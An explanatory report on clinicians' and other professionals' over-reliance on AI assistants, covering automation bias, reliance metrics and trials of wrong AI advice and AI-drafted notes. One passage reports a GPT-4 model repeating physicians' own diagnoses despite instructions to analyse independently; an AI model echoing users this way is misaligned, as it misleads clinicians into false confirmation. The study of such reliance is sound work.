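# Staff over-reliance on AI assistants in regulated professions: what training, labelling and audit can do

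## What is over-reliance on an AI assistant?

Over-reliance on an AI assistant means accepting wrong output when one's own judgement or a reasonable check would have avoided the error. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output when one's own answer is wrong. Both matter most in work that somebody has to sign. Doctors, nurses, social workers and lawyers increasingly start from software-generated suggestions and drafts, but they remain personally answerable for the final decision or document. The harm from a wrong output depends largely on whether they notice the error.

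### Three kinds of assistant

Some tools suggest a decision. An electrocardiogram machine, for instance, prints a proposed diagnosis next to the heart trace, and the doctor confirms or corrects it. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of primary care in one Swedish region, covered 988 patients in whom the software had reported one of those two rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left 36 of these errors uncorrected, and 12 patients then received anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots and raise the risk of bleeding, without good reason. The researchers used past patient records, so they could not observe how closely each doctor had looked at the trace before agreeing.

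Other tools draft text for a professional to edit. A solicitor asks a chatbot for a letter setting out a client's claim, or a nurse opens a patient's message and finds a reply already written. There is more to check in a draft than in a single answer. A page of fluent prose may contain thirty statements, one of them false, and if the draft omits a fact, nothing in the text points the reader to the omission.

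An AI scribe records a consultation or meeting and drafts the official note. Health services also call this ambient voice technology, and social work departments often call the products AI transcription tools. A GP talks to a patient with the microphone on, and a structured note is ready for approval soon after the patient leaves. If nobody keeps the recording, the GP can check the note only against memory, which is less reliable by the end of a full clinic.

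### Why human review is the standard safeguard

A profession is regulated when the law reserves a title, or a type of work, for people who hold a licence or appear on an official register. These professionals are personally accountable, so a regulator can investigate a doctor or a social worker by name, restrict what they do, or remove them from the register. Blaming their employer's software does not settle the complaint. They must also keep accurate records, because other people act on them. If a discharge letter gives the wrong dose, the next doctor may prescribe it, and an error in a child protection file may reach a court.

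Because of these duties, organisations that introduce AI often offer the assurance that a human reviews its output. Unlike software, the professional holds a licence that can be taken away. The professional also already has a duty to get the record right and usually knows the patient or client, so the organisation can fit the new tool into an existing chain of responsibility. But this arrangement assumes that a reviewer who is responsible for catching errors will catch them, which research on automation gives reasons to doubt.

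### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over other evidence. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes two errors that follow from it. A commission error happens when people act on wrong output without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. For example, a doctor might prescribe anticoagulants because of a mistaken printout, even with a normal trace in view. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when a pharmacist lets a dangerous combination of drugs through because no alert appeared. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies both errors to psychological practice and treats them as an improper transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgement to the software.

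Over-reliance is something a person does in a particular case, and automation bias is a tendency that is one of its several causes. Another is lack of time to check, which can lead a doctor to over-rely on software they do not especially trust.

The concept came out of aviation. As computers took over navigation, fuel calculations and fault detection in the cockpit, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, studied how airline-type automation affected pilots' vigilance. Their findings on accountability are relevant to licensed work generally. Making pilots more accountable in the experiment had no significant effect on performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The second result came from an analysis after the fact, so it may only show that careful people feel responsible. Medical researchers found similar errors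 in computer-aided reading of mammograms and heart traces. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), also in a paper titled *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields. They noted that most research showed better overall performance with decision support, but often overlooked the new errors that the support introduced.

Skitka's own experiment shows both effects. Eighty students performed a simplified flight task with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.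 Yet over all 100 events they averaged about 89 correct responses, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same pattern in a clinical task. They asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for simulated patients, with one seriously unsuitable medicine hidden in each scenario. Without alerts, students missed the unsuitable medicine in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the alert system was running but failed to flag the problem, they missed it in 78%, which is worse than with no system. False alerts also led them to withhold a safe medicine in 64% of scenarios, against 7% without alerts. The students could open a drug reference with one click and had been told to double-check every alert. They were not yet practising doctors, and the faulty version of the system was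 wrong in every scenario, so the percentages are a poor guide to error rates on a ward, and the comparison between no system and one that fails to flag a problem is more useful.

The fullest recent official summary is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. The size and persistence of the bias vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The report highlights an experiment in which 2,784 people did an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Annotation is very different from signing a prescription,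 but the effort finding should concern anyone who designs review screens, because most require one click to approve a suggestion and several to correct it.

Bengio and colleagues discuss remedies including giving users accurate expectations of a system, making them think slowly before they accept its output, and running "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests its staff. They add that how useful these measures are depends heavily on context. People often hand work to AI because it is convenient, so a remedy that makes them do the work again removes part of the benefit.

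It is less clear whether generative AI makes the bias stronger. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible because fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. The review identified no studies that had tested the idea directly.

### How researchers measure reliance

A researcher has to know what a person would have decided alone to tell over-reliance from ordinary agreement. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use a two-step procedure in which the person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Without the first answer, a researcher who sees a wrong final decision cannot tell whether the AI misled someone who could have solved the case or the person could not have solved it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues point out that these are ethically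 very different.

They set aside the cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because there nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. The cases of disagreement yield two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right

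RSR = cases in which the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both.

In an invented example, a clinician sees 100 cases. In 70 of them, the clinician and the AI are both right from the start. In 20, the clinician is wrong at first and the AI is right. The clinician switches to the AI's answer in 14 of these, so RAIR is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. In the remaining 10, the clinician is right at first and the AI is wrong. The clinician keeps the right answer in 6 of these, so RSR is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. The AI has helped to correct 14 errors and introduce 4, so accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but four patients are worse off than they would have been without the tool. The table compares this clinician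 with others who see the same 100 cases.

| Invented clinician | RAIR | RSR | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| The example above | 70% | 60% | 14 | 4 | 90 |
| Follows the AI every time | 100% | 0% | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Switches 18 times, mostly in the wrong cases | 40% | 0% | 8 | 10 | 78 |
| Always tells right advice from wrong | 100% | 100% | 20 | 0 | 100 |

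In the example, following the AI every time gives the same accuracy as following it more selectively, but leads to 10 introduced errors instead of 4. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would not show this difference.

Real data show the same pattern. In *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012), 26 British GPs each answered 20 simulated prescribing cases, before and after seeing computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 13.1% of the 520 cases, and a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%. The 5.2% is a share of all cases, but only about 156 came with wrong advice. If the GPs were first right in roughly half of those, as they were overall, they gave up about a third of the right answers that the bad advice put at risk. This is a rough estimate from a small sample,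 but it shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

Clinical researchers have started to report both rates. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports them for dermatology. But most of the evidence behind the measures comes from outside clinical research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices rather than people trained in the task or in AI.

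The two-step procedure also suits some tools better than others. A radiologist can record a reading before seeing the AI's suggestion, but a GP who uses an AI scribe writes no first version of the note to compare with the final one. For drafts and notes, researchers can instead put deliberate mistakes in the text, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Why high use is not over-reliance

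Heavy use of AI is not by itself over-reliance. Managers can easily count how often staff accept AI output, and the research literature has equivalent measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for the agreement fraction (the share of all decisions that match the system's) and the switch fraction (the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer). Raees and Papangelis object that neither figure accounts for whether the advice was right. In the invented example, both clinicians switch in 18 of 30 disagreements, but one gains ten right answers overall while the other, who switches in the wrong cases, loses two.

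A GP who approves 98 of 100 scribe notes unchanged is not necessarily over-relying on the tool. Perhaps the GP read all of them closely and only two contained a mistake. A colleague who uses the tool only once a month, but accepts the one wrong suggestion it produces, has over-relied on it. Surveys of trust don't show whether staff over-rely on a tool either, because they measure an attitude, and reliance is behaviour. People sometimes follow advice from a source they distrust and overrule sources they generally trust.

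Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which show no pattern. If all of an AI's errors were random and undetectable, the best policy would be to always follow whichever was more accurate on average, the AI or the person. Case-by-case review is worthwhile only where something can reveal the error, such as a gauge, a source document, the patient's own account or the professional's knowledge. Accepting a wrong output is therefore not over-reliance if no reasonable check would have exposed the error, however serious the consequences.

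### Labels, training and audit

Employers and regulators have three main ways to improve how staff review AI output. Before review, training aims to change what staff expect of the tool and how they check it. During review, labels identify AI-generated content so that reviewers check passages they might otherwise take for a colleague's work. After sign-off, auditors compare a sample of approved decisions or notes with the evidence to find errors that reviewers missed.

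## How far do wrong AI suggestions change clinicians' decisions?

Wrong AI suggestions made clinicians less accurate in most experiments, but the measured loss ranged from almost nothing to about 60 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how difficult the cases were.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written descriptions. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Alongside their usual reference sources, they could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were given the recommendations unaltered, while the other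 half were given a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so these results include the roughly 30% who never looked at it. The flawed-advice score also appears to average all six vignettes. If so, the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably larger than 14 points.

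However, the 14-point gap reflects both over-reliance on bad advice and the loss of good advice, because every physician in the comparison group had correct advice and nobody worked without any. A physician who spotted and ignored all three errors would have had to solve those vignettes unaided, and would probably still have scored lower than a colleague given correct recommendations. The physicians also consulted the recommendations whenever they liked, so there are no initial answers made without advice from which to calculate relative self-reliance.

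### Wrong advice, or wrong AI advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not of AI in particular. This is a reasonable objection, because a senior colleague's mistaken opinion or an error in a referral letter can also mislead a clinician. To isolate automation bias, Qazi and colleagues would have needed to compare the chatbot with a human or printed source.

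A further trial could settle the matter by giving physicians identically worded vignettes and errors, and telling them at random that the text came from an AI system, a specialist colleague or a reference book. If scores fell equally in all three groups, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. A larger fall in the AI group would show an additional effect of automation. A fourth group with no advice would separate the harm of a wrong suggestion from the loss of a right one. Some experiments on AI labels already vary the named source of advice.

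Whether clinicians are misled more by wrong advice from AI than from a colleague matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. A patient who gets the wrong treatment because of AI is no better off if a colleague would have misled the doctor just as easily. But if the source makes no difference, practice in checking all kinds of advice will probably achieve more than warnings about AI in particular. A faulty AI tool can also mislead more clinicians than a mistaken colleague can, because it can repeat the same error to everyone who uses it.

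### Do clinicians learn from the outcomes they see?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice an AI tool's mistakes as results come in. Its two experiments had final samples of 105 and 118 doctors, recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

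The patients' classification made no difference to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| Experiment | AI's label for the patient | Share of patients treated | Doctors' average rating | Right answer |
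|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, doctors judged the drug almost correctly for patients labelled low-sensitivity but overrated it for the others. They also withheld the drug from nearly half of the low-sensitivity group, who would have benefited as much as the others. In the second experiment, doctors overrated the drug for all patients, and more so for those the AI had marked as sensitive.

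Vinas and colleagues suggest that following the label distorts the evidence a doctor sees. A doctor who treats most of the highly sensitive patients sees many recoveries after treatment but has few untreated patients to compare them with. If most patients would recover anyway, a useless drug appears to succeed most of the time. Consistent with this, doctors who gave the drug more often in the second experiment also tended to rate it as more effective, although this correlation does not establish the cause. In the first experiment, doctors' general attitudes to AI and their ratings of this system's reliability had no significant effect on how often they treated patients.

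The doctors reasonably followed the classification at first, because they had no medical history, examination or test result to compare it with. They also did not know whether anyone had validated the system. But they should have changed their minds more after seeing 60 outcomes. Doctors have far more information about real patients, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often they would be misled in a clinic. It still casts doubt on the idea that clinicians will discover a tool's faults by using it, particularly as they rarely get such immediate and complete feedback in practice.

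The experiments also lend some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. The same research team had earlier found this pattern among internet users in a version of the task that did not explicitly describe the classification as AI-based, so a label that looks official may be enough to produce it.

### Evidence that clinicians can resist

Not every study finds that wrong advice does much damage. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care physicians each assessed 12 cases from photographs of skin conditions, typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each. They had help from an AI system that was right in about 79% of the cases. Some physicians saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the important parts of the image, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by a large language model.

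With AI help, the share of cases in which the physician's first choice was right rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw. The study also tested 623 lay people on a simpler task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when a language model explained a correct prediction and fell by 21.1 points when it explained a wrong one. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

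That is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases. If that rate also held where the AI was wrong, its suggestions could have made them less accurate in only about one in nine of those cases, because they would have missed the diagnosis in the rest anyway. The result shows that bad advice did little additional damage on a very hard task, but not how well these physicians would keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it on an easier one.

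A trial in lung pathology avoids this problem because its participants were usually right without help. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with an AI system called PulmoFoundation and once without it, in randomised order and four weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it. Only 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%) went from a right diagnosis to a wrong one that matched the AI's error.

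The figure is low in large part because the system was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. For 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong when reading the case without AI, so the prediction may have changed nothing. The other 12 were the harmful switches. Pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120.

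These counts allow a rough estimate of relative self-reliance. The pathologist was right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings. At least 12 of those 39 right answers, or 31%, were lost, so relative self-reliance was no more than about 69%. The same 12 readings can be described as harm in 0.2% of all cases or as the loss of nearly a third of the right answers that the AI's errors put at risk. Some of the losses may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings a month apart.

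The trial also shows that human review can be of limited use when the reviewer and the software find the same cases difficult. Without AI, the pathologists were right in about 83% of all readings, but in no more than a third of the readings where the AI was wrong. Their final answers avoided the AI's error in only about one in five of these cases.

### The cost of ignoring right advice

In the same trial, under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, but pathologists using it were right in 91.7%. In well over 300 readings, the final diagnosis was wrong although the AI's was correct, compared with 12 harmful switches. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that pathologists who had been wrong on their own adopted the AI's correct answer slightly less than 60% of the time. A hospital that responded by urging its pathologists to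 be more sceptical of the AI could easily have made their diagnoses worse.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar gap between how well a model performed alone and how well doctors performed with it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports the figures. Fifty physicians, half of them with access to a language model, worked on up to six vignettes. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using conventional resources. The model on its own scored 16 points above the conventional group. Physicians may have rejected good answers, which would be under-reliance, but they may also have asked the model poor questions and so never seen its best answers, which would not.

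According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than medical AI alone. The article cites algorithm aversion as one reason, meaning the tendency to override advice from software even after learning that the software is more accurate. This tendency is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts.

Newer AI systems that show more of their work may change how often clinicians trust wrong answers and reject right ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied "agentic" AI, a model that can search the literature, analyse images or run a clinical calculator while it reasons. Three physicians ranked answers to 315 examination-style cases from OpenAI's o3 model with these tools, the same model without them, and the older GPT-4o. They ranked the agentic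 model first in 49 of the cases it got wrong (23.9%), compared with 27.4% for the version without tools. They did not rank a right answer first in 4.6% of cases for the agentic model and 52.9% for the version without tools.

These percentages are weak evidence about reliance, because the physicians made no decisions of their own. They had to put one answer first even if all three were wrong. Yan and colleagues also counted it as distrust when a right answer came second, which could happen only because another right answer was better explained. It is more telling that the physicians preferred the agentic model's reasoning in 84% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines, although its final answers were right in only 35%.

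### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Experience reduces the effect of wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. As in the Pakistani trial, the baseline is accuracy with correct suggestions. The drops therefore overstate how far wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from its unaided level, though the difference between the groups is still substantial.

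*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. Xu and colleagues found that 320 medical students were more deferential than physicians on the same skin cases. However, the study classed participants as deferential if they got no case right when the AI was wrong, which includes people who could not diagnose those cases as well as people who followed the AI. Some of the link between deference and inexperience therefore comes from how the study defined deference.

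Less experienced clinicians also have more to gain from AI. In the pathology trial, it raised accuracy by 12.5 points for junior pathologists and 4.4 points for senior ones. If experts are also more prone to algorithm aversion, they may follow fewer wrong suggestions partly because they reject more correct ones. A department that restricted AI to its senior staff would avoid some errors but give up much of the benefit.

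Explanations are a less dependable protection. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, predictions from a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers either. That study's estimate was very uncertain, though, with an odds ratio between 7 and almost 7,000, and its outcome counted unchanged answers as well as those that got worse.

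Many researchers recommend that clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports this as a possible design lesson from the dermatology study. In that study, showing physicians a language model's explanation before they answered raised the proportion who deferred to it by 19 percentage points. However, the order made no significant difference to final accuracy, measured after the physicians had seen each case twice.

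*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of this idea. Seventy American physicians diagnosed vignettes with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs and comment on any disagreement. For 27 physicians, the AI gave the first opinion. The other 43 wrote down their own answers using conventional resources, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

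Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI output first and 82% when they saw it after answering on their own, while answers given before seeing any AI output averaged 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher.

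This does not refute the case for committing first. The model scored 87% on its own and the researchers planted no errors, so clinicians who saw its advice early mostly saw good advice. Committing first should help when the advice is bad, and this trial contained too little bad advice to test that. There was some, though. In the second-opinion group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell after the AI's input in 12 cases, or 8%, and rose in 52.

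Everett and colleagues also found that when physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, the model tended to repeat them, despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A clinician could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. Software that completed its own analysis before receiving the clinician's answer would avoid this problem.

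The evidence on time pressure is less direct. In an editorial on the Jabbour study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Khera and colleagues argue that the usual pressures of clinical work would probably compound errors from automation bias. This is reasonable, especially since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when output is harder to verify. But none of the trials described here randomised how much time clinicians had. Physicians in the Everett trial spent more than ten minutes on an average case, which is generous for a busy clinic. The pathologists' median time fell from 95 to 76 seconds with AI, but we cannot tell from the time alone whether they worked more efficiently or looked less carefully.

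### Why the percentages are not real-world error rates

The frequency of AI errors affects the results partly through simple arithmetic. A tool introduces an error when the clinician is right at first, the AI is wrong, and the clinician then gives up the right answer. Suppose that clinicians working alone are right in 80% of cases, that they abandon 30% of their right answers when the AI contradicts them, and that the AI's errors are unrelated to theirs. If the AI is wrong half the time, as in the altered arm of the Pakistani trial, it introduces 12 errors per 100 cases. If it is wrong 2% of the time, it introduces about 0.5 per 100, even though the clinicians are just as susceptible.

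The AI's errors and the clinician's are often related. The pathology trial suggests that both make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so wrong AI suggestions replace fewer correct answers but are also harder to catch.

The frequency of errors may also change how clinicians behave. Frequent mistakes could put them on their guard, in which case an experiment with many planted errors would understate how readily they follow a rare one. A long run of correct suggestions could make them less careful. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. They did not run a version without the correct start, so its effect is unknown. None of the trials described here varied only the error rate. This is a serious gap because, as models improve, clinicians will increasingly meet errors that are rare and come after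 hundreds of good suggestions.

Another limitation is that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static vignettes or structured tasks, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes. In a vignette, somebody has already taken the history and chosen the relevant findings. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, and so has more chances to discover that a suggestion is wrong. But a wrong suggestion early in the consultation could also influence which questions the doctor asks. Figures from routine care are scarce. The Swedish study of heart traces provides some, but nobody recorded what those doctors would have decided without the printout.

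## How well do clinicians check text that an AI has drafted?

Clinicians miss many serious errors when they review AI drafts, even though in routine care they use only a minority of the drafts written for patient messages. In a simulation, primary care physicians failed to correct about two-thirds of the errors planted in the drafts.

### From author to reviewer

A doctor who answers a patient's message without a draft has to recall what could cause the symptom and work out what else they need to know. If they cannot remember the patient's current dose, they have to look it up before they can finish the sentence. A doctor who is given a draft can skip these steps. They can read it from start to finish, notice nothing odd and approve it without forming their own answer first, which a proper check would require.

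Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote that she was worried about constant nausea. The AI's reply suggested that the medication might require her to adjust her diet, while the physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. The AI's reply contains no obvious falsehood, so a reviewer looking only for false statements could easily have approved it.

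*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the study behind this example, suggests that the problem is common. Clinicians asked about symptoms in an estimated 36% of their replies, while small language models without special instructions did so in 2%. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Clinicians who would have started by asking a question therefore often have to review a draft that already gives an answer.

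Reviewing plausibly makes people think less than writing does, but the studies described here do not test this directly. A direct test would give clinicians the same messages with and without a draft and count the dangerous replies in each group.

### Planted errors in patient messages

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports the simulation with planted errors. A patient portal is a secure website where patients can write to their clinic. The researchers, from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, recruited 20 practising primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. They asked each physician to review and edit 18 AI-generated replies before "sending" them to fictitious patients.

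Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes serious errors in four of the AI-drafted messages. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

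According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors.

These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without correcting its errors. If at least 65% missed an error and at most 45% sent the draft unedited, then at least 20% of the physicians, or four of the 20, changed something else and left the error in. A clinic that treated any edit as proof of careful review would have overlooked these failures.

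In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. They also mention that workloads are heavy and that it is hard to think of another diagnosis after reading a plausible one. The simulation's results cannot show which of these explanations is right.

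The study also had no group of physicians who wrote their replies unaided. Some participants might have given outdated vaccination advice or overlooked the blood clot anyway, so the AI may not have caused those errors, although a reasonable check could still have caught them. Because the study tested 20 physicians on four errors, "two-thirds" is a rough estimate of how often clinicians miss such mistakes.

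Serious errors are probably rarer in real drafts than the four in 18 that these physicians saw. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7% of its drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### Are omissions harder to catch than false statements?

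In principle, false statements should be easier to catch than omissions. A false statement is on the page, and a reader can compare it with what they know. To notice an omission, the reviewer must already have in mind what a complete text would include, and a draft makes it easy to skip that step. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI scribes and related tools, gives much the same reason why omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

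Stanford University (2026) describes an AI-written hospital summary that correctly reported a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Without those facts, a reader could easily conclude that the original infection still needed treatment. A physician rated the summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

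However, the experimental evidence that people are worse at catching omissions than factual errors is weak. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out that the physicians in the MedStar simulation caught both about equally often, between a quarter and a third of each. With only four planted errors, the simulation can't settle the question, but its results don't support the theory.

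Results were more mixed in a small audit of emergency department notes. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one fabrication in 50 AI drafts. The fabrication recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The same six physicians had also written notes by hand for the cases with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. Many of the missing details were probably unimportant.

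Omissions seem to be the more common kind of error in AI notes. But O'Kane and colleagues report that, in a direct comparison, AI was less likely than clinicians to leave information out and more likely to add irrelevant or invented material. Omissions are therefore a reason to check AI notes carefully, but not a good reason to prefer notes that clinicians write themselves.

Software cannot yet reliably replace the human reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* mainly examines language models that evaluate clinical notes, and these models tend to miss omissions. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including different prompts and repeated votes, but none made the models good enough at detecting omissions in a particular note.

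### Fewer edits, more errors

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, edit AI-written and human-written text. The study used 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days. Each had two versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. The patient's own clinicians wrote one, and software built into the hospital's record system produced the other using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

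Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations (invented or mistaken entries). The researchers did not tell them who or what had written each text. Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited pairs without knowing their origin.

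Residents changed 31.5% of the AI text on average, compared with 44.8% of the physician text. The attending physicians judged the edited AI versions more complete but somewhat less accurate. In 26% of their 200 comparisons they found that the physician version had fewer confabulations, and in 9.5% they favoured the AI version. They saw no difference in the other 64.5%. Where they favoured the physician version, the difference was usually slight. Overall quality was about equal.

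Small and colleagues interpret the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. The completeness ratings support this, and so do the edits themselves. Residents cut similar amounts from both versions but added an average of 359 characters to the physician texts and only 197 to the AI texts, which suggests that less was missing from the AI texts. But residents may also be less inclined to check a full, well-organised draft against the record for errors, so we cannot tell from the number of edits whether the draft was good or the reviewer was lenient.

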